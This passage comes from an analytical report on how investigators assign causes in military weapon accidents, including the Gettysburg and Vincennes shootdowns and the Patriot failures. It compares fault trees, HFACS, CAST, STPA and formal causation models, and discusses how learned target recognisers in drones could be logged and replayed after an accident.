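Investigators then look for evidence on each branch, and there is plenty for IFF. Shukla writes that the ship's logbook for the previous week showed an average of eleven failures a day in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode. The crew had to reset the system five times in the five hours before the accident. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent faults, which includes out-of-date IFF data on the screen and IFF data that did not match CEC. A Navy officer told reporters that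 the IFF software problem affected other ships as well as cruisers.

The evidence on the last two branches of the second line is weaker. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, reconstructed the accident from unnamed sources in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. In his account, CEC was down that night. One operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but did not insist.

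Engineers can use the finished tree to identify the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that lead to the accident. If a set contains only one fault, the system has no backup at that point. Here every set contains several faults, so the ship seems well protected.

That impression depends on the faults being independent. Eyer claims that one Aegis program held up three kinds of message: IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and electronic-warfare reports. Suppose each kind fails to arrive 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would be missing 0.1% of the time. If a shared software fault also blocked all three 1% of the time, the total would be about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A fault tree that showed the three kinds of message as separate branches would hide this common-cause failure.

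The Navy has not publicly confirmed Eyer's claim about the shared program, but officials said they had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, although it also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. These statements are compatible only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

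A fault tree is less useful for analyzing the captain's decision. It can include his order as one condition among several, but it doesn't show why the order seemed right to him.

### Sorting the human factors

Investigators using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sort their findings into four levels, from the people closest to the accident to the organisation above them. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed HFACS around 2000 for accidents in US naval aviation. They built on psychologist James Reason's comparison of an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

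| Level | Findings on the *Gettysburg* accident |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The captain ordered fire on friendly aircraft. Crew members missed warning signs or did not voice their concerns. |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The watch had just changed, and the new team did not know that IFF was failing. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to land a helicopter. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty. |
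| Unsafe supervision | The cruiser's team received only a few printed slides of the strike plan, without the part on air defence. The strike group's staff gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. |
| Organisational influences | The Navy shortened the joint exercise. *Gettysburg* operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. |

The lower half of the table concerns people far from the cruiser's consoles. One of them, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, was the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation. He accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that the group's equipment and training created.

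HFACS is most useful for comparing many accidents. If a navy finds poor supervision in 30 of its last 50 accidents, it has a reason to change how it supervises crews. For a single accident, sorting causes into categories can be arbitrary. The crew did not report the five IFF failures that evening, which counts as an unsafe act because the strike group's standing orders required a report. But a crew that sees eleven failures a day may come to regard them as normal, in which case the fault lies at least partly with the officers who tolerated them.

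The table also doesn't show how the findings affected one another. It lists both the change of watch and the faulty IFF under preconditions, but the danger came from the two together. A team that had spent the evening resetting the equipment might have doubted an "unknown" label more than a team that had just come on watch.

### Control and false beliefs

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is designed to reveal these connections. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based it on STAMP, her model of accidents as failures of control across a whole system. In STAMP, a controller can be a person, a program or an organisation that issues instructions, receives feedback and acts on a process model, which is its picture of the situation. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when every component works.

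Investigators begin a CAST analysis by stating the loss and the rule that should have prevented it. Here the loss is the jet, and the rule is that ships must not fire on friendly aircraft. The investigators then draw the control structure, which covers everyone and everything responsible for enforcing the rule. For each controller, they ask what it did and why that made sense at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses that affected several controllers at once, and write recommendations.

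Shukla explains that an air warfare commander on *Truman* controlled the fighters, while the air defence commander on *Gettysburg* controlled the defence against missiles. The people who knew where the jets should be were therefore on a different ship from the people who decided what to shoot at. The two groups had to coordinate closely, but crew members from the air wing could not recall anyone from *Gettysburg*'s air-defence team attending the rehearsal for the strike.

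The strike group also worked under "command by negation", which allowed subordinate commanders to act unless a superior stopped them. Silence from the carrier therefore counted as permission, and *Gettysburg*'s crew could not tell whether the carrier's staff had checked the tracks and agreed or had not looked at them.

| Controller | Belief | Actual situation | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
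| *Gettysburg*'s watch team | IFF and Link 16 were working | Both had faults | Nobody had told the new watch about the IFF faults |
| *Gettysburg*'s captain | The two tracks were cruise missiles | They were jets coming in to land | The lead jet's check-in with the carrier |
| Strike group's staff | The cruiser could identify aircraft | Its IFF had failed five times that evening | The cruiser's reports of those failures |
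| Crew of the first jet | The missile was going after a drone | It was coming for them | They had switched off their electronic-warfare equipment to land |

Accounts differ on the third row. Shukla writes that the strike group did not know about the cruiser's IFF problems, whereas Air Force Times reports that the group had done little about a series of IFF failures. The staff may have known that the equipment was unreliable without knowing how bad it was that night.

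The false belief in the first row was probably a major cause of the failure, because it changed what an "unknown" label meant. Suppose the watch team gives a new track a 10% chance of being a missile, and missiles never answer an IFF query. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly jets fail to answer, silence raises the chance to 92%. If faults hide half of all friendly replies, silence raises it only to 18%. A team that wrongly thinks its equipment works will therefore be far too sure that a silent track is a missile, even if its reasoning is otherwise perfect.

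These percentages are invented, but the mechanism fits what the Navy found. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. An investigator using CAST would then ask how the crew could have known better. A warning on every console when IFF fails would have helped, as would a checklist for handing over the watch.

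Shukla recommends tighter procedural control whenever IFF or data links are unreliable. The cruiser might then need the carrier's explicit approval before firing at an unidentified track. Waiting for approval would delay the response to a real missile attack, so commanders would have to decide how degraded the equipment must be before the stricter rule applies.

CAST takes more work than the other methods and depends on honest interviews, since no instrument records what a captain believed. It also doesn't rank the causes it reveals. Engineers can use a related method, STPA, to draw the same kind of control structure before a weapon is deployed.

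### Would the missile still have hit the jet?

To test whether a factor mattered, investigators can imagine the same events without it and ask whether the missile would still have hit the jet. If not, the factor was a cause. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test.

The captain's order was clearly a cause, because without it the ship would not have fired the missile. An identification friend or foe (IFF) reply on the screen would probably also have prevented the shot. Eyer writes that Aegis automatically queries every target before a launch and does not let the ship fire at one that gives a valid Mode 5 reply.

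The delay in ordering a cease-fire probably fails the test. By the time the staff on the carrier heard of the engagement, the first missile was in the air or about to be. An order within seconds might conceivably have saved the first jet, because in American doctrine "hold fire" includes stopping missiles already in flight if technically possible. An order a minute or two later would have come too late for that jet, and the second missile missed anyway. The delay still put people in danger, including the crew of the third Super Hornet. If investigators apply the test only to the harm that happened, they can overlook failures that came close to causing more.

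Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. Under the but-for test, everyone who could have stopped the first shot but did not is a cause, so the list of causes can become very long.

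The test is also harder to apply to general conditions such as training. Nobody can say with confidence what the watch team would have done after a ten-day exercise instead of a two-day one.

### When two faults were each enough

A different problem arises when either of two faults would have caused the failure by itself. Suppose *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment failed to receive the jet's reply, and the ship's software would have kept the reply off the screen even if it had arrived. If engineers had repaired only one of these faults, the captain would still have seen no friendly label, so neither fault was a cause according to the but-for test.

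In symbols, let E be 1 if the equipment fails and 0 if it works, let S be the same for the software, and let M be 1 if the reply is missing from the screen. Then

M = max(E, S)

On the night, E and S were both 1. Changing either one to 0 leaves M at 1.

In 2005, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation that handles this case. It allows investigators to change other conditions before they apply the test. To check the equipment, an investigator first sets S to 0, as if the software had been sound. M then equals E, so the reply is missing if the equipment fails and appears if it works. The equipment fault therefore counts as a cause of the missing reply. The same steps with E set to 0 show that the software fault is also a cause.

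Without limits on these changes, almost anything could count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore require, roughly, that the outcome still occurs under the changed conditions as long as the suspected cause is present. A cause must also have no unnecessary parts. The colour of the ship's paint is not a cause because no permitted change makes the missing reply depend on it.

In 2015 Halpern proposed a stricter version, in which investigators may hold other conditions only at the values they actually had. Under this version, the two faults together are the cause, and each alone is only part of it. Under either version, engineers must repair both faults.

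Holding conditions at their actual values also helps investigators identify a cause when something else would have led to the same loss. If a second ship had also fired at the jet, and its missile had arrived a few seconds after *Gettysburg*'s destroyed the target, *Gettysburg*'s missile would not count as a cause under the but-for test, because the jet would have been lost without it. But the second missile hit nothing in this scenario. If investigators hold that fact fixed and remove *Gettysburg*'s missile, the jet survives, so *Gettysburg*'s missile was the cause.

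Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how much each factor contributed:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other conditions an investigator has to change before the outcome depends on the factor. The captain's order scores 1, because the jet's fate depended on it without any other change. Each of the two IFF faults scores 1/2 for the missing reply, and if four faults had each been sufficient, each would score 1/4. A fault with a low score is still unsafe to leave in place, since any one of those four could hide the next reply on its own.

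All of this depends on having the right equations, which are easy to write for a receiver and a program connected in series. No comparable formula exists for how a captain under attack would have responded to one more warning, so investigators have to rely on judgment in that case.

### What a learned component adds to the inquiry

Engineers can trace a message through conventional software and find the instruction that delayed it, but a learned recogniser has no such instructions to read. If a weapon that uses one attacks a tractor, investigators can still learn a great deal by rerunning the recogniser, but only if somebody has kept the right records.

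Investigators need the images exactly as they reached the model, because compression or cropping can change the label. They also need the exact version of the model, its thresholds and the target profile in use at the time, since developers may have updated the fleet the week before. The log should include the scores for every label and any warning that the image was unfamiliar. These records must share one clock, or investigators may match a label to the wrong image.

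A record of the operator's screen matters just as much, because a system can hold information that its operators never see. In Eyer's account of *Gettysburg*, the operator who recognised the jet pressed the button to report it, but the report did not get through. A log of button presses alone would suggest that the captain had been warned. Investigators would need recordings of the captain's screen and the voice circuits to check whether the warning reached him.

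With these records, investigators can replay the attack. They first run the stored model on the stored images and check that it gives the same labels as it did during the attack. Then they change one thing at a time. If the model labelled a tractor on gravel as a howitzer, they can replace the gravel in the image with grass and see whether the label changes. They can also run the previous version of the model on the same images to learn whether an update introduced the error.

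The problem of two sufficient causes can also arise in this test. Suppose the tractor was carrying a long pipe that looked like a gun barrel, and either the pipe or the gravel was enough to produce the label "howitzer". Removing only one would leave the label unchanged, so investigators have to try removing each separately and both together. Edited images can also mislead them, because a badly replaced background may be unlike anything in the training data and cause its own error.

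A successful replay can show what the model responded to, but not why people put that model in the weapon. To find out why, investigators would have to extend the control structure to include the developers who chose the training images, the testers who approved the model and the officers who decided where to use it. Investigators also need logs that include test results and the reasons for each update.

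Preserving sensor data is a practical obstacle for small drones. A thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, two bytes per pixel and 30 images a second produces about 20 megabytes of raw data per second, or nearly 24 gigabytes in a 20-minute flight. A memory card can hold that much, but the explosion will probably destroy it. The drone could instead transmit the scores and one small picture of the target every second. At 20 kilobytes each, the pictures from the whole flight would total only about 24 megabytes. Investigators could then see what the drone was looking at, but they could not replay every decision. A drone with no radio link could not send even this much.

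### Wreckage, secrecy and redaction

A US official told TWZ that the Navy never recovered the Super Hornet's wreckage, which is probably at the bottom of the Red Sea. Investigators could not examine its transponder and data-link equipment to find out whether the jet had been transmitting its identity. Eyer heard that it was not transmitting on Link 16. If so, part of the fault would shift from the ship to the aircraft. But both crew members survived and could describe what they saw, and the second jet landed safely with its equipment intact. After an attack by a drone without a link, there may be no surviving equipment and no crew to question.

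Secrecy affects outsiders more than the investigators. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who led the inquiry, headed a different carrier strike group, so he was in the Navy but outside the units under investigation. His team could read the logs and question the crews, but readers of the public version cannot check most of this work. Breaking Defense describes that version as the most heavily redacted of the four reports on the *Truman*'s deployment, and Air Force Times notes that many of the conclusions are redacted.

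The Navy also withheld the names of those responsible and any penalties. A senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." A causal analysis needs the technical details far more than the names. Without those details, outsiders can draw the fault tree and the control structure but cannot determine whether one software fault blocked several kinds of message, as Eyer claims. The Navy has a legitimate reason to hide some of them, because an enemy who knew exactly how IFF fails could exploit it.

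No armed force appears to have published a causal analysis of an accident with a weapon that uses machine learning to recognise targets. The closest public equivalent is the press investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike, but the reporters had no log from the drone's software.

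## Why do analysts of the same accident name different causes?

Analysts can agree on every event in an accident and still disagree about its causes, because they differ on how far back to look and whose decisions to include. After the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American officials blamed Iran and the ship's crew, while later researchers blamed displays that engineers had designed more than a decade earlier. None of the weapons in these disputes used machine learning, so the evidence concerns crews, displays and procurement, not mistakes by software trained to recognize targets.

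### Three explanations and their predictions

In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow published normal accident theory, which concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody planned. Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so a fault in one affects the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that such systems will sometimes fail badly however careful people are. His theory predicts that accidents will begin with small faults that combine unexpectedly, and that backup equipment can make things worse by adding interactions.

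High reliability theory is more optimistic. Its supporters studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres that had fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. They credit constant training, learning from small failures and deferring to experienced people on the spot. If they are right, accidents should happen mostly where crews are poorly trained or organisations ignore warnings. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a reason to doubt that a good safety culture among operators would be enough for autonomous weapons: the operators may not be able to see what the weapon is doing.

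In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes a third explanation, based on how armed forces buy software. American forces have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements at the start, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects this process to produce confusing displays, hazards that developers missed because they did not know how crews would use the system, and known faults that nobody fixes.

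### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz after one group had fired on its helicopter. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship opened fire on the boats at 06:43 UTC. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

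The ship's Aegis combat system detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. The airliner answered IFF queries with a civilian code throughout its flight, but an operator also saw a reply in a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. That reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had set his equipment to query the area around the airfield, and he had to move the query area by hand to follow the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals unusually far.

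The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas in late June, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. *Vincennes* and another ship broadcast nine warnings, five of them on a military distress frequency, and got no answer. The investigators found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing, so an airline pilot who heard a warning might not have known it was for him.

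Meanwhile one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat centre. Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds later. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from *Vincennes* and killed all 290 people aboard. Just over seven minutes had passed since the radar first detected the airliner.

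Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and the ship's data tapes show a steady climb to 13,500 feet. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

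### Why the crew reported a descent

The investigators could not explain from the data why people had reported a descent. They consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously reject information that does not fit. Kristen Ann Dotterway, who reconstructed the events in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, instead blamed information overload and poor displays.

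The operators' consoles showed altitude as a number, but not whether it was rising or falling. To tell, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on a scratch pad. The large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude, so he relied on what others told him. His main adviser on air defence had the correct figure on his console but did not check it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted.

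Dotterway's reconstruction also includes the change of track number described earlier. If the change misled the crew, the descent they reported was real, but the aircraft descending was a Navy plane landing on a carrier. This is harder to check because the tapes did not preserve what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles, including which tracks they called up.

The rival explanation, that someone read falling distance as falling altitude, fits one detail of the reports. The petty officer described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who mistook distance in miles for altitude in thousands of feet would have seen exactly that rate, because each mile closer would look like 1,000 feet lower. The match is suggestive, but a person under stress might also guess a round number like 1,000.

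### Matching the explanations to the facts

| Explanation | Facts it accounts for | Facts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | A stray IFF reply, unusual atmospheric conditions, a changed track number and a gun battle coincided within minutes | An engineer had asked for a climb-or-descent indicator years earlier |
| High reliability theory | The captain's adviser did not check his console, and an inexperienced officer held an important air-defence post | The ship had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, and no training could add a missing indicator |
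| Software development | The consoles did not show climb or descent, and Aegis gave no alert when it changed a track number | Other crews used Aegis without shooting down an airliner, and *Vincennes* entered Iranian waters during the gun battle |

The engineer was Matt Jaffe, who worked in the 1970s for RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. Jaffe told Ding that he had argued for the indicator until he was "literally screaming" at his boss. His managers replied that the display had little room, that too much information might overload crews, and that the radar's beam was too broad vertically to measure climb reliably. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for it. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting lasting a few hours, and it sent senior officers who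 had never operated such systems.

Even a crude indicator would probably have shown that the airliner was climbing, because it rose more than 3,000 feet in its last three minutes. The managers' argument is reasonable only for small changes in altitude.

It is less certain that the indicator would have saved the airliner. Two senior officers reviewed the investigation and disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report decided whether the ship fired, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, the poor display does not explain the deaths, although it does explain the false reports.

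The ship's preparation gives some support to high reliability theory. The Navy sent *Vincennes* to the Gulf at short notice, so it missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a different post and replaced him with a less experienced one. Crist thought this had removed a second check on the reports. However, the experienced officer, who was advising the captain, failed to check his console and passed on the error. The captain deferred to him as a trusted expert, which is what the theory recommends.

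The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says that the crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before *Vincennes* fired. This account makes it harder to argue that the mistake was inevitable. But the two ships differed in their displays, their crews and the pressure they were under, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

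All three explanations give little weight to the rules of engagement. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate *Stark* in 1987, Washington made clear to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls such rules a "permissive cause" of the shootdown. The rules allowed a captain to fire on an aircraft that had not attacked, but they did not make anyone misread a display.

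### A known fault at Dhahran

The failure to intercept the Scud at Dhahran in 1991 is a clearer test because engineers understood the fault beforehand. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer stored a value that was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

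3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the software searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

Restarting the computer reset the error to zero. Technical specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction. According to *Machine Failing*, they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without a restart. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

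The fault was simple and predictable, so normal accident theory fits this case poorly. The software development account fits well because the developers had misjudged how soldiers used their product. Ding goes further and argues that no improvement in the Army's culture or structure could have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, because an organisation that passed on warnings well could have ordered every battery to restart its computer several times a day until the corrected software arrived.

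### The Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts these failures with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, whose programmers worked in short cycles and tested each version with users. The software began to fail because there were more flights than it could handle. Liaison officers told the programmers what planners needed, the programmers tried changes on a separate copy of the software, and within 12 hours they had made several fixes. The US military directed 2,627 flights during the operation.

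The speed of the repair supports Ding's claim that close contact between programmers and users helps an organisation fix faults. It is weaker evidence that such contact prevents accidents, because the software did fail and much of the praise came from people who ran or used it. The stakes were also different, since a scheduling error might have forced an aircraft to land at the wrong airport, whereas a hurried change to a weapon's software could lead to a new kind of mistaken attack. Ding himself suggests that continuous updating may not suit nuclear command systems.

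### What the Patriot's designers left to its crews

Some causes of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns dated back to the 1980s, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise the system's software. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

Testers had also found before the war that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Ding counts this as evidence for his account because a known hazard stayed in the system. But training could have warned the operators even if the software stayed faulty, so high reliability theory also partly explains the accident. Normal accident theory better explains the loss of the F/A-18, if Postol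 is right that two radars together created a false missile.

The Army's own researchers also shifted their attention from operators to designers. After the shootdowns, the Army's research laboratory began the "Patriot Vigilance Project" to study whether crews were disciplined and alert enough. The researchers eventually reviewed 20 years of the system's development and warned against putting too much blame on the operators.

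Ding's other case is the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The designers of the ship's touch-screen steering had not consulted the Navy's human factors specialists. The captain did not understand some of the automatic functions, so he often ran the system in a backup mode. That mode removed safeguards and let several stations take over the steering, which confused the crew. The workaround made the ship more dangerous, although supporters of high reliability theory usually see an experienced crew's freedom to work around procedures as a strength.

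### How much four cases can establish

Ding chose all four cases himself. He picked the three accidents partly because other writers had used them to illustrate the two older theories, which makes them a fairly demanding test of his own theory. They also involve different armed services, contractors and equipment, but all are American because he needed access to archives and people to interview.

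The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. If nine in ten American military systems of that period came from a waterfall process, and the process had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would all involve waterfall systems 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To measure the effect, researchers would need accident rates for many systems, including waterfall systems that worked safely and frequently updated ones that failed.

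Ding's method also favours his theory. He looks for evidence that a poor development process made a system complex or left its crew unable to manage it, and he counts this as support even when complexity or training was the immediate cause. Design always comes before use, so he will often find such a link. The link makes the development process a plausible contributor, but it doesn't show that a different process would have prevented the accident.

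Jaffe was recalling an argument from almost 50 years earlier, and events since then had seemed to prove him right. His account is therefore weaker evidence than a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress. The office's staff finished their interviews months before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers. They found that crews in Aegis tests could often work out the direction, timing and type of the mock attack beforehand. The Navy could learn little from such tests about how a crew would cope with an unexpected aircraft during a gun battle.

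### How an inquiry's mandate shapes its findings

The official *Vincennes* inquiry asked what information Captain Rogers had, whether it was correct and what else influenced his decision. Those questions led investigators to focus on the people in the combat centre. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the inquiry's 153-page report and none to RCA.

The inquiry was also close to the organisations it might have criticised. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, served on the staff of the command running operations in the Gulf. According to the US Department of Defense, he named four officers as parties to the investigation, all from the ship or the task force above it. The technical experts who analysed the tapes included staff from the Navy office responsible for Aegis. They knew the system best, and data from *Sides* supported their finding that Aegis had measured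 the altitude correctly, but their office had an interest in how the public judged its product. The team held its formal hearings in a week and finished the report within a month, which left little time to trace decisions from the 1970s.

Such limits are common. Chris Johnson, who wrote a handbook on military accidents, told Ding that military operators usually staff these boards and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. An inquiry with a narrow mandate can still be accurate and useful. The public, the dead passengers' families and the Navy all needed to know quickly whether the radar had failed.

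When parts of Fogarty's report leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the findings blamed the operators for misreading the radar data. Crowe agreed that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that engineers improve the displays for rapid decisions. He treated the design as something to improve but not as a cause of the accident. These positions are consistent only if departing from its specification is the only way a system can fail. But a system can perform as designed and still mislead its crew if the specification omits something they need.

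### Human error and the captain's responsibility

Human error contributed to the shootdown. The petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending when it was not, and the captain's adviser did not look at the correct figure in front of him. But these errors explain little unless we also know why trained people made them. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, although the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. When several people make the same mistake with the same equipment, replacing one of them may not prevent the next accident.

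An inquiry that stops at the operator can leave the hazard in place. Suppose, using invented rates, that operators under fire misread a climb as a descent once in every 200 tracks when the display gives only numbers. Crews would make about ten such errors in 2,000 tracks, whoever is at the console. The Navy could discipline the operator each time and still expect about ten more in the next 2,000. If an arrow beside the number cut the rate to one in 2,000, crews would make about one error over the same number of tracks.

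The opposing argument is that commanders remain responsible for the decision to fire. Rogers knew that his information was incomplete, and Aegis did not launch the missiles on its own. If every engineer and official who worked on a system over 20 years shares the blame, nobody may have to answer for the deaths. A captain who expects to be held responsible for a mistaken attack also has a reason to demand confirmation before firing, for example by asking a second officer to read out the altitude.

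The Pentagon did not hold Rogers at fault. Crowe concluded that he had acted reasonably on what he knew, and held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the adviser was faulted for not verifying what he told the captain. Papers released by the US Department of Defense with the report show that the defence secretary withdrew an administrative censure of one officer on Crowe's advice. After the *McCain* collision, by contrast, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody who had bought or designed the steering system faced similar consequences.

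Several people can share responsibility for the same accident. A captain can be responsible for firing without enough confirmation, and procurement officials for approving a display that made confirmation difficult. Sharing responsibility matters even more when a weapon operates with the human out of the loop, because the commander's last decision comes at launch. Whether that decision is reasonable depends on what the commander knows about the weapon's faults, so developers who don't disclose a known fault share responsibility for what follows.

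## Can these failures be found before a weapon is deployed?

People can find some of these failures in advance. Patriot specialists knew about the clock error before the Scud hit Dhahran, and testers had seen the system mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles before it shot down the Tornado, but neither warning prevented the deaths. Engineers look for faults by reasoning about a design and by testing it. The public evidence on how well these methods work comes from worked examples, statistics and self-driving cars. No armed force appears to have published how many failures these checks caught or missed in a weapon with a learned recogniser.

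### STPA and the abort command

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the STAMP model of accidents to a system that may still be being designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The farm drone is again the example, this time with a human on the loop who can send it an "abort" command.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a farmer or, for the army, the survival of the howitzer. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "the drone is flying at something other than its target".

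Next they draw the control structure. Commands pass from the operator to the drone's software and on to its motors and fuse, while feedback returns as video and a marker around the target. The drawing alone can expose a fault. For example, an operator who is supposed to abort when the lock moves cannot do so if the screen does not show the lock.

The analysts then go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe.

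| How the command is unsafe | Example for "abort" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not abort after the lock moves from the howitzer to a tractor |
| Given | The operator aborts above friendly troops, and the drone comes down on them |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command arrives when the drone can no longer turn away |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The drone obeys only while it receives the signal, so it resumes the attack when jamming cuts the link |

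The last row applies only if "abort" is a continuous signal. For a single button press, the row would be empty, as it is in the handbook's table for pilots who switch off a brake computer. Analysts reverse each row to get a requirement. For example, a drone that has received an abort command must not resume the attack when it loses the signal.

In the last step, analysts work backwards from each row to its possible causes. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts these causes into four classes by where in the control loop the trouble starts. Suppose the drone hits the tractor. The operator may have seen the lock move and hesitated, or the video may have frozen on an old picture of the howitzer. Or the operator may have pressed the button in time, but either jamming blocked the command or the drone received it and its software ignored it. Each cause needs a different fix, and a louder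 alarm would help only with the hesitation.

The repairs can create new problems. Leveson and Thomas note that letting several operators abort directly saves time, but each may assume that another will act. They also recommend listing unsafe commands even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. For example, the anti-collision system on the unmanned craft in the Baltimore collision was off.

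Analysts can leave out situations they never imagine, such as a tractor carrying a long pipe, even though the handbook describes the four types of unsafe command as provably complete. STPA also uses worst-case assumptions and gives no probabilities, so a team can rank its findings by the severity of the loss but not by how often it would occur.

The handbook's examples of dangerous false beliefs include a controller thinking that an aircraft is descending when it is climbing, which is the mistake the crew of *Vincennes* made. These steps would probably have exposed the missing climb indicator in the 1970s, but Matt Jaffe noticed it without STPA and his managers overruled him.

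### Following one message up and down the chain

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts from the messages that people and machines exchange. "Left shifting" means doing the work earlier in a project.

Their method, published in December 2025, has five steps. Analysts diagram the person's and the machine's actions in parallel lanes, as cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each point they go through a general list of failures, rewrite the relevant ones for the system they are studying, and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

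For messages from the machine, the list covers six properties:

- accuracy, or how often the output is acceptable
- bias, or whether the bad outputs follow a pattern
- variability, or whether the same input always gives the same output
- stability, or how much a small change in the input alters the output
- uncertainty, or how the system handles and reports confidence
- robustness, or how well it copes at the edge of the conditions it was designed for

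For the human side, analysts ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

Suppose the drone shows a "lock uncertain" warning to help the operator decide whether to abort. When analysts ask whether the warning is stable, they find a possible fault, because it may flicker when the recogniser's confidence score is near the threshold. Upstream, they find that passing shadows move the score by a few points. Downstream, an operator who has seen twenty flickers may ignore the next one and let the drone hit the tractor, while another may abort at every flicker and waste good drones.

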